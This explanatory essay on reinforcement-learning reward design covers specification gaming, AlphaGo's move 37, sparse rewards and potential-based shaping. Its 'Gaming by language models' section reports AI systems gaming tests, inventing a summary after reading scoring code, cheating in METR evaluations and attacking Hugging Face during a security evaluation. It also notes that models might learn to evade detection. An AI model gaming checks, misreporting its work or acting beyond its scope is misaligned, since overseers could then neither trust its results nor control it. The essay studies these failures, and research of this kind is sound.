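The programs also always had an opponent of about their own strength. An untrained network would win about one game in a hundred against Gammontool, so each result would carry only about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when the players are equal. Pollack and Blair found that networks trained against a weak fixed opponent learned quickly at first and then slowed down. Networks trained against a strong one improved very slowly until they began to win more often. A network that trained against itself did better than either, because its opponent improved with it.

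A weakness of self-play is that the opponent tends to share the learner's blind spots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that were trained to defeat KataGo and did so. KataGo's training games had not prepared it for opponents that played so differently from itself. Its reward for winning was not at fault, since losing to these programs earned it nothing.

In a two-player game without draws, self-play also guarantees that one side wins, however badly both play, so the learner sees successes from its first game. A robot alone in a maze, by contrast, may never reach the exit. Every attempt then earns zero, and the reward gives it no reason to prefer one route to another.

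## New strategies and specification gaming from the same search

A program that receives reward only for a result is free to use any method that produces it. That freedom let TD-Gammon find a better opening than the one experts had played for decades. It also lets a program earn the reward without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so it reinforces both kinds of behavior.

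### What separates a discovery from a loophole

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection, using a fitness score instead of a reward. It defines creativity as inventing something original and effective. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as a high-scoring action that a model's developers or users did not intend.

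These definitions overlap because a good new strategy also scores highly without anyone having planned it. "Did not intend" therefore has to mean that people do not want the action once they see it. An unexpected strategy that scores highly is a discovery if the score measures everything the designer cares about, but it may be exploiting a loophole if the score leaves something out.

| | Wanted result | Unwanted result |
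|---|---|---|
| Expected method | A six-legged robot walks on its feet | A language model writes code to satisfy a test that evaluators deliberately made wrong |
| Unexpected method | The robot flips over and walks on its elbows | A simulated creature, scored on speed, grows tall and falls over |

The elbow-walking robot comes from Antoine Cully's team, which wanted a set of different gaits for a robot that might lose the use of a leg. The team searched for the fastest gait for every pattern of foot contact, including one it thought impossible, in which no foot ever touched the ground. For that pattern the search found elbow-walking, which suited the team's purpose. If the robot had carried a camera on its back, the same gait would belong in the right-hand column.

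Two more cases from Lehman and colleagues show that whether a result counts as a new strategy or as specification gaming depends heavily on the designer's purpose. In one, digital organisms gained fitness by following a trail of nutrients and lost some by stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One organism scored perfectly by counting its steps and stopping at the right number. In the other case, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks ignored the objects and based each response on the reverse of their most recent reward.

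Both programs exploited a regularity in the test. Lehman and colleagues consider the step counter a legitimate solution. They consider the alternation trick a failure of the fitness score, because the second experiment was about learning and the networks had avoided learning. But the fixed step count would also have been a loophole if the first group had wanted an organism that could follow trails of any length.

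An unexpected method calls for more checking than a familiar one. Designers test a reward against the methods they can think of, so they have the least reason to trust it to score a method correctly if they never considered that method.

### Move 37

The most famous unexpected method in machine learning is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone that Lee had just played on the fourth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit and usually avoid it so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent build territory along the side. One commentator checked his screens in case there was a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture. Lee took unusually long to reply, and he resigned after 211 moves.

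Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, explains that this was the program's estimate of how likely a human was to play it. It could estimate this because its training had begun with human games.

The estimate also influenced which moves AlphaGo examined. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that the move's estimated value must have been very high to overcome such a low probability that a human would play it. That value combined a network's prediction of the winner with the results of quick simulated games. If the designers had rewarded AlphaGo for playing like an expert, training would have discouraged the move.

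Fan Hui says no experienced human would ever have played it. But Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win. The odds therefore show that the move was a very rare choice, not that it was beyond human players.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, makes the same distinction as Lehman and colleagues. He says anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a creative move must also be effective. He considers Move 37 critical to the win, but AlphaGo won four of the five games and might have won this one without it, so the result alone cannot prove him right. Still, the move could not have been a loophole, because the rules of Go define winning completely.

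Commentators took another of AlphaGo's surprising moves, move 167 in the same game, for a blatant mistake. AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. For a designer who wanted large wins, this would be specification gaming, or at least the result of rewarding the wrong thing.

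### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn a strategy that a program found for itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that were new to human players and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They represented each idea as a direction in the network's internal activity, linked to a plan of several moves. They kept an idea only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if examples of it helped another program that had not encountered it before. They chose positions where the idea mattered and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

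Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four improved. Converted from percentages, three of their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth rose from 6 to 7 out of 16. In total, they answered 13 of 52 puzzles correctly before studying the calculations and 24 of 52 afterwards.

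In one position, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because of that weakness. A reward for capturing pieces would have counted against this plan.

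The evidence that the players learned is modest. Every player saw AlphaZero's calculations, so no comparison group could show how much of the gain came from practice or from easier puzzles. Answers were also counted as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues think the players may have been drawn to familiar strategies.

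### Results that the reward described badly

Most tasks lack the exact rules for winning that Go and chess have, so a reward that names only the result can have gaps.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that he hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. This scored well because taller bodies move further when they fall. A uniform pole 10 metres tall that topples about its base moves its centre 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres per second, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Sims fixed the problem by letting the creatures settle before he began to reward movement. He changed what the reward measured but still let the creatures evolve their own way of moving, as the principle recommends.

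Correcting a reward once is not always enough. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot into the air.

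Software tests have similar gaps. GenProg repairs faulty code by evolution, scoring each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order, not that it contained the same items as the original list. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely each program's output matched stored target files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave perfect scores to itself and all its competitors.

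Experts may leave out a condition because it seems too obvious to state. An evolved lens system outperformed two published designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Gaming by language models

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave a language model a programming problem in which they had deliberately made one of the tests expect a wrong answer. The model had three attempts, saw the expected outputs after each one, and could withdraw if it noticed a mistake. They counted code that passed every test as gaming, because it could not be a correct solution. The option to withdraw gave the model an honest alternative, even though passing the tests could be seen as meeting the user's stated requirements. In another setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize an article from a file that was empty. It read the scoring code,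 which checked only the format, and made up a summary.

Every leading model the study tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. The study also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which included rewards for answers to maths and coding problems that a program could check. In every pair, the model with this training gamed the score more often, with relative increases from 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

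This suggests that training on checkable results encourages gaming, even in tasks unlike those used in training. But some of the models also learned from other kinds of reward, and some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in a task to cheat. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies the task prohibited. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily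 on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | No interval reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which is a reason to doubt the highest estimate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

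In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog, gives OpenAI's results as 48.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but on a single test that OpenAI designed around a problem it already knew about, and it does not rule out other kinds of gaming.

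### Checking a method nobody understands

An evaluator who cannot follow a method can still check the result more thoroughly than the reward did. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a solution to the multiplexer problem, in which a program uses some of its inputs to decide which of the others to pass on. The solution seemed to have too few rules to be correct, so the team suspected a fault in the scoring. They tested it on every possible input, and it passed every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

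Exhaustive checking is practical only for small problems. A multiplexer with 11 inputs has 2¹¹, or 2,048, cases, while one with 70 inputs has about 10²¹. For larger problems, the evaluator can change the conditions and see whether the method still works. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that perfectly distinguished two signal frequencies, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on peculiarities of one chip. Testing it on another chip or in a warmer room would have revealed the problem, even to someone who didn't know how the circuit worked. In Go, playing against new opponents is a similar test, so an evaluator can find out whether moves like Move 37 win games without understanding them.

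A suspiciously good score is a reason to look closer. When Robert Feldt evolved controls for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck, he got nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, because they produced forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero. But the organism that counted its steps also had a score its designers thought impossible, so a high score alone doesn't show whether the search found a new strategy or gamed the specification.

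None of these checks helps much if the evaluator left something out when describing the desired result, because the behaviour will still pass a more thorough test of the wrong result. Someone then has to examine the behaviour itself and judge whether people would accept it. Another option is to limit agents to strategies an overseer understands, but this could also exclude moves like Move 37.

Evaluators can read the reasoning a language model writes before it acts. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against it, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR found the model's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR warns that if later models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to evade detection, and that tests before release cannot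 rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

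## Why designers put guidance in the reward anyway

An agent has to earn some reward before it can learn from it. If it is rewarded only for finishing the task, it may fail for so long that learning never starts. This problem, called *sparse reward*, is the main reason designers add guidance.

### How long random play takes

Suppose an agent must make n correct choices in a row, each between two options. A wrong choice sends it back to the start, and the only reward comes after the nth correct choice. Until then the agent picks at random.

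Let Eₙ be the average number of choices it needs. It first has to get n − 1 right in a row, which takes Eₙ₋₁ choices on average, and then make one more. Half the time that last choice is wrong and it starts again:

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ

This simplifies to Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2. Since E₀ = 0, the general formula is Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2, which gives averages of 2, 6, 14 and 30 for one, two, three and four choices. For ten choices the average is 2,046. For twenty it is 2,097,150, so a robot that made one choice per second would wait about 24 days on average for its first reward, and each further choice would roughly double the wait.

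If the designer adds a reward after the tenth correct choice, the agent first reaches it after 2,046 choices on average. If the agent learns the first ten choices from that one success, it can repeat them in every later attempt and guess only the rest. It then needs about 1,024 more attempts, or 12,286 choices, to finish. The total is about 14,300 choices, less than a hundredth of 2.1 million. The added reward must be small enough that the agent doesn't prefer to make a mistake on purpose to collect it again.

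OpenAI met a milder form of the problem in Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. It rewarded its agents for several events in the game, with weights based on what expert players thought important. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) quotes OpenAI's finding that a version rewarded only for winning and penalised only for losing "trained an order of magnitude slower". That version still learned, so the guidance saved computation but was not essential.

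### A glider that learned from the wind

Birds and gliders can climb without power by circling in thermals, which are rising columns of warm air. Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to soar in turbulent environments*, trained a simulated glider to do this in a box of turbulent air one kilometre on each side. Each trial lasted two and a half minutes. Once per second, the glider could bank five degrees further to the left or right, or keep its angle. It sensed whether the rising air was getting stronger or weaker, and whether one wing was getting more lift than the other.

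The obvious reward for the glider is the altitude gained by the end of the trial, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider did not learn successfully from this reward in trials of realistic length, because the final reward had too little effect on early decisions. Letting the final reward correct earlier estimates directly, as in TD-Gammon, did not solve the problem.

After trying many alternatives, Reddy and colleagues got the best results with a reward at every step:

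R = u + Ca

Here u is the vertical speed of the wind at the glider, a is the rate at which that speed changes, and C is a fixed weight whose exact value mattered little. The glider wandered and sank before training, but afterwards it climbed in spirals as birds do. Its performance levelled off after about 250 trials, and it almost never hit the ground, though the height it gained still varied widely between trials. The team later applied the work to a real glider, according to a news release from the Salk Institute (2018).

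In the 2018 edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise against putting guidance in the reward. About 400 pages later, they describe this study, including the failure of the altitude reward. Barto had reviewed the paper for the journal.

But the successful reward still comes close to following the maxim. In the main experiments, the glider sank through the surrounding air at a nearly constant rate. Its gain in altitude was therefore roughly the sum of the vertical wind speeds it met, minus a constant, so the first term rewards altitude as the glider gains it. The second term largely cancels out over a flight, because the changes in wind speed add up to the final wind speed minus the starting one. Discounting makes the cancellation inexact, but the successful reward still changed when the glider was rewarded much more than what it was rewarded for.

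The reward also left the method open, with no instruction to fly in spirals. A version that optimized only the next reward climbed much less than one that optimized rewards over about 100 seconds.

### When the best reward differs from the goal

A stronger objection to the principle comes partly from Barto himself. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates the designer's goal from the agent's reward. The designer scores the agent's whole lifetime, and the best reward is the one that leads that particular agent to the highest score. If the agent has limited time to learn, that reward may include things the designer does not care about.

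In one experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its score went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry, and drinking earned nothing. However, the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one gave the highest score:

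| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. That row penalises thirst by an extra 0.04, although thirst does not affect the score directly. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one had a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty was critical, because some other reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

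The thirst penalty is clearly a means rather than an end, because a designer would drop the penalty if the agent could eat more while staying thirsty.

An agent can also lack memory or foresight. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could not see a worm until it reached the worm's square, and it did not remember which corridors it had checked.

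This experiment gave the bird an extra reward for variety. When the bird repeated an action in the same square c steps after last taking it there, it earned 1 − 1/c times a weight. It therefore earned half the weight after two steps and nine-tenths after ten.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.09 |
| Random movement | 60 |
| Reward for eating and for variety | 745 |
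| Able to keep track of where the worm could be | 1,153 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than chance because it expected food where it had found food before and got stuck. The best reward gave variety a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. A reader who saw only these weights would probably not guess that the designer wanted the bird to eat worms.

Sutton and Barto accept in their textbook that the agent's goal should sometimes differ from the designer's. They compare the designer to evolution. People cannot directly sense the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. Sutton and Barto add that these preferences may do harm in environments unlike their ancestors'. The comparison also illustrates the risk of rewarding a means, because the liking for a taste remains when the taste no longer indicates good food.

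These experiments don't justify adding a bonus just because it sounds helpful. The researchers measured every candidate reward against the designer's actual goal, and most designers have neither the time nor a fast enough simulator to test thousands of rewards. Sutton and Barto repeat their warning against rewards for subgoals in the same section of the book.

### What designers do in practice

Most designers work by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward this way (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). The sample is small, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also found that trial and error was pervasive in published work on self-driving cars. It also found common flaws in those rewards that simple checks could detect.

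Sony's racing program for the game Gran Turismo shows how designers end up adding reward terms. Mathewson recounts that the developers initially rewarded progress around the track. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect progress rewards without risking a collision, so the developers added a reward for passing other cars. Someone who cared only about winning would want neither reward for its own sake.

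Booth and colleagues also watched experts design rewards, and found that they tended to judge each action in each situation separately. A learning algorithm maximizes the total reward, which can favour quite different behaviour. In the food and water task, for example, being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so an expert might give it a small positive reward. An agent could then collect that reward indefinitely by staying beside the water. Booth and colleagues also found that designers can tune a reward so closely to one learning algorithm that it works badly with another, which they call overfitting.

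Researchers still think choosing a reward is hard enough to need special tools. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of the same food and water task. The experiment tested whether measuring how well a reward agrees with an expert's rankings helps practitioners choose one.

Walking robots are a good example of current practice, because falling over is much easier than walking. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small humanoid that an operator controls through a virtual-reality system. Its reward has 16 terms. Sorted by the test of ends and means, they fall roughly into four groups:

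| Purpose | Terms, with their weights |
|---|---|
| Doing what the operator commands | Walking speed (2.0), turning speed (1.0) |
| Protecting the robot | Contact with the arms, body or head (−10), joint limits (−10), joint torque (−0.002), joint velocity (−0.002), joint acceleration (−0.000025) |
| Depends on what the designer wants | Tilting body (−5), rocking body (−2), size of motor commands (−0.125), changes in motor commands (−0.15) |
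| Walking in a particular way | Gait pattern (0.75), foot clearance (1.0), tilted feet (−5), slipping feet (−2), departure from a reference posture (−0.125) |

The weights do not show which terms matter most, because the quantities they multiply have different units and sizes.

Only the first two terms state the job. Avoiding damage is also a goal, but torque and acceleration measure it only indirectly, so a designer would prefer a direct measure of wear. The third group is harder to classify. Keeping the body steady may be part of the goal for a robot that handles objects while it walks, but for a robot that only has to cross a room, it is a guess about how to stay upright.

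The last group of terms prescribes a method. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) explains that similar terms for other humanoids are meant to encourage distinct steps instead of shuffling, and to discourage sliding feet and an overly wide stance. If a shuffling robot followed commands better and did itself no damage, most designers would let it shuffle. There may still be a good reason to include the terms, because a shuffle that works on a simulated floor may fail on a real one. In that case the terms compensate for an inaccurate simulator, and a more accurate one would make them unnecessary.

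Designers also differ on how strongly to reward a gait. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which trained a four-legged robot, uses the same general formula for gait as the miniature humanoid. It gives gait a weight of 10 and walking speed a weight of 5, while the humanoid's weights are 0.75 and 2. Both choices may be sensible because the robots differ, but a designer couldn't derive either one from the goal of a robot that follows commands.

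Some roboticists are moving back towards shorter rewards. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, some of which strictly prescribe how the robot should move. The paper's recipe relies mainly on rewards for following the commanded speed and direction, and adds other terms only if the robot needs them. Having fewer terms also makes tuning faster. The recipe's success suggests that much of the usual guidance is unnecessary, at least for robots trained in fast simulators.

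### Whether better exploration would be enough

A defender of the principle can reply that these cases show weak exploration. On this view, rewarding the result was right but the agent was bad at finding it, so the designer should improve the exploration and leave the reward alone.

The twenty-choice task shows how much a better search can achieve. An agent that can tell how many correct choices it has made, and remembers which choices sent it back to the start, makes each mistake at most once. On average it needs 125 choices to finish, 20 in the successful run and 105 in failed attempts. It finishes about 17,000 times sooner than the random agent, with the same sparse reward and no guidance.

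Part of the food and water experiment also supports this reply. Singh and colleagues compared two kinds of reward that depended only on hunger. The first was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, while the second could also be negative when the agent was hungry. The goal is the same in both, because subtracting a constant from every step does not change which behaviour is best over a lifetime of fixed length. Yet agents given the first kind did very poorly. The likely reason is that the agent's starting estimates were close to zero. When familiar actions bring negative rewards, untried ones look better, so the agent explores more.

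Sorg and colleagues tested the reply more directly by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, and no extra reward improved on the reward for eating alone. A bird that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. For birds between these extremes, the reward for variety helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from the designer's goal.

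However, better exploration during training would not overcome the limits of the bird that could not see the worm. The worm kept moving and the bird could not remember where it had looked, so the bird needed to keep searching for its whole life. Removing the reward for variety after training would have left it stuck again. So the weak-exploration reply applies to agents that have not yet found a good policy, but not to agents that cannot represent one.

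Two experiments would help decide which explanation fits a particular task. In the first, the designer trains one agent with guidance and another without it, scores both on the result alone, and repeats the comparison with better exploration, more memory or more training. If the advantage of guidance disappears, the guidance was making up for something the designer could have improved instead. In the second, the designer continues training an agent that learned with guidance, but now rewards only the result. If its performance holds up, it needed the guidance only to get started. For the humanoid, that would mean removing the gait terms once the robot can walk and testing it on a real floor.

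Better exploration cannot help if the task gives no sign of progress. Suppose a lock has 20 on/off switches and opens only when all are in the right position, and a partly correct setting gives no clue. Even an agent that never repeats a setting needs about 524,000 attempts on average. A designer who knows some of the positions can save the agent most of that work, but doesn't have to do it through the reward.

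## Putting guidance in the starting value function

A designer who knows some of the lock's switch positions can put them into the agent's starting estimates. Suppose the designer is confident about ten of the 20 switches, which leaves 1,024 possible settings. The designer gives each of these a starting estimate of 0.5 and every other setting zero. The agent always tries the setting with the highest estimate, then replaces that estimate with the reward it received. It opens the lock after about 512 attempts on average, instead of 524,000.

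If the designer is wrong about one switch, all 1,024 attempts fail, their estimates drop to zero, and the agent moves on to the other settings.

### The textbook's proposal

The 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook gives a formula for this. The designer leaves the reward alone and adds a guess, v₀, to the agent's estimate of each state's value (equation 17.10 in the book):

v̂(s, w) = wᵀx(s) + v₀(s)

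Here x(s) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the state s. The agent learns the weights w, and wᵀx(s) is the weighted sum of the features. If the weights start at zero, the first estimate is v₀.

A good guess saves time because values otherwise spread slowly. Suppose a maze's exit is 20 moves from the start, all estimates begin at zero, and the agent corrects each estimate using only the next one. The first time it escapes, only the estimate for the last cell before the exit rises. The second escape also raises the estimate for the cell before that, so the agent must escape 20 times before the estimate for the starting cell changes. With a good v₀, the estimates point towards the exit from the first move.

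Training can also correct a bad guess. In the locked-door example, the designer guessed 0.95 for a waypoint whose true value was about 0.38, so the learned part of the estimate has to reach −0.57. This works if some feature distinguishes the waypoint from other cells. If a neighbouring cell has the same features, the agent can't lower one estimate without lowering the other.

The agent must also visit a state to correct its estimate of that state's value. It soon discovers an overestimate because it seeks out states with high estimates, but it may avoid a state it has underestimated and never discover the error.

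Sutton and Barto say v₀ can be added to any kind of value function, including a neural network, but warn that doing so does not always speed up learning. Updating a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the values of states the agent has never visited can change at any time during training. A good initial guess may therefore be lost before the agent can use it, and the network may not replace a bad one with the right value.

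### An extra reward that cancels out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a designer can put the same kind of guess into the reward without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a *potential*, Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state seems. Each move from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem holds for any potentials the designer picks. Müller and Kudenko add that no other form of extra reward is safe without assumptions about the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the word "shaping" only for potential-based rewards.

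The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. For three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear twice, with opposite signs and the same discount, so they cancel. For a path of n moves, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because it is already in s₀ when it chooses. If the path never ends, the other term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, conclude that the extra reward lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The best action therefore stays the best, even when moves have random results, because every possible path from the state changes by the same amount.

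The cancellation requires the extra reward to use the same γ as the agent's learning rule. If episodes end, a matching γ is not enough, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer disappears. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential and γ = 0.95, entering the first goal brings 950 and entering the second brings 109.5, so the agent learns to choose the wrong goal.

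Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. The agent then loses, on its last move, whatever potential it had built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

### The waypoint again

A potential fixes the waypoint that led the agent to go in circles. Suppose Φ is b at the waypoint and zero everywhere else. Stepping out of the waypoint now earns −b, and stepping back in earns 0.95b. Discounted to the time of the first exit, that 0.95b is worth 0.95²b, which exactly cancels the discounted penalty for the next exit, two steps after the first. Circling forever therefore earns −b in total. Going to the goal earns −b for leaving and then the discounted reward of 0.95, a total of 0.95 − b.

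| b | Bonus: circling | Bonus: going to the goal | Potential: circling | Potential: going to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.877 | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.974 | 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 9.74 | 0.95 | −1 | −0.05 |

With the potential, going to the goal is always better by 0.95, so the designer no longer has to find a safe size for b.

The potential also keeps the waypoint from making a longer route worth more than a shortcut. On the six-step route, the agent gains 0.857b for entering the waypoint on the third step and loses 0.857b for leaving on the fourth. These cancel, so the route is worth 0.774 and the shortcut that misses the waypoint is worth 0.857, the same as before the designer added anything.

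### Why a potential equals a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potentials have the same effect on learning as a suitable set of starting values. His proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking the action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move it makes this change:

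Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, α sets the speed of learning, and "max" picks the highest Q-value in the next state. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate.

Wiewiora compares two learners. The first receives the extra reward, while the second receives only the ordinary reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. Their errors after the same move are:

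- First learner: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)
- Second learner: r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it can come out of the "max", which makes the two errors equal. Both learners therefore change their Q-values by the same amount, and the values still differ by exactly Φ(s). The same argument applies to every later move.

The learners also have to choose actions in the same way, which they do if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of them leaves those differences unchanged. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual methods meet this condition, including picking the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. The proof also assumes a fixed potential and a separate table entry for each state and action. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline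 Data* (2025) calls the conditions for equivalence unrealistically strict and cites work showing that some forms of shaping provably help agents that learn a model of their environment.

For tasks with a limited number of states, Wiewiora recommended simply setting the starting Q-values. For continuous states, such as the position of a robot, he thought potentials might still be useful, since they can express distinctions that the learner's own value function cannot.

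The algebra also works for a neural network if the designer adds the guess to the network's output as a separate term, as in Sutton and Barto's equation. The network then makes the same corrections as it would with the extra reward. Training the network beforehand to output the guess is different, because later training can overwrite the guess.

### What the equivalence means for the maxim

Taken literally, the maxim means that designers should put a guess about good states in the starting value function, not in the reward. But Wiewiora showed that if the guess is expressed as a fixed potential, the learner behaves identically either way. Sutton and Barto acknowledge his result in the notes to their 2018 edition and call setting the starting value function the simpler idea.

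The kind of information matters as well as where the designer puts it. A potential works like a forecast of how well things will go from a state, and the agent gives back the credit for reaching that state when it leaves. With a plain bonus, the agent keeps the reward for having been there, whatever happens next. By the test of ends and means, a potential is still a means, because the designer would replace it with a better guess, but it cannot outweigh the end.

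Some of Mataric's progress estimators may therefore be more compatible with the maxim than they appear. An estimator that rewards a robot for each metre it gains and penalizes it equally for each metre it loses is a difference in potential, apart from the discounting. But the rewards for variety that kept the simulated bird searching for worms never cancel, so they change which behaviour is best, and a starting value function could not have replaced them.

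The theorem also covers only the best policy, not how quickly an agent finds it, and a designer with a limited training budget may care mostly about speed.

### How much a good potential helps

Wiewiora warns that starting values strongly affect learning speed. If they are below the true values, an agent may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the task to find the goal even once. If they are above the true values and moves have predictable results, that time grows only polynomially. Potentials carry the same risk because they are equivalent to starting values.

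Müller and Kudenko showed how serious this can be by testing agents that had to travel from one corner of a 25-by-25 grid to the opposite corner. They set each square's potential to its true value under the best policy, which should be the best guidance a potential can give. The total reward is then zero for an optimal move and negative for any other. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose Q-values started at −1 or +1 had still not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

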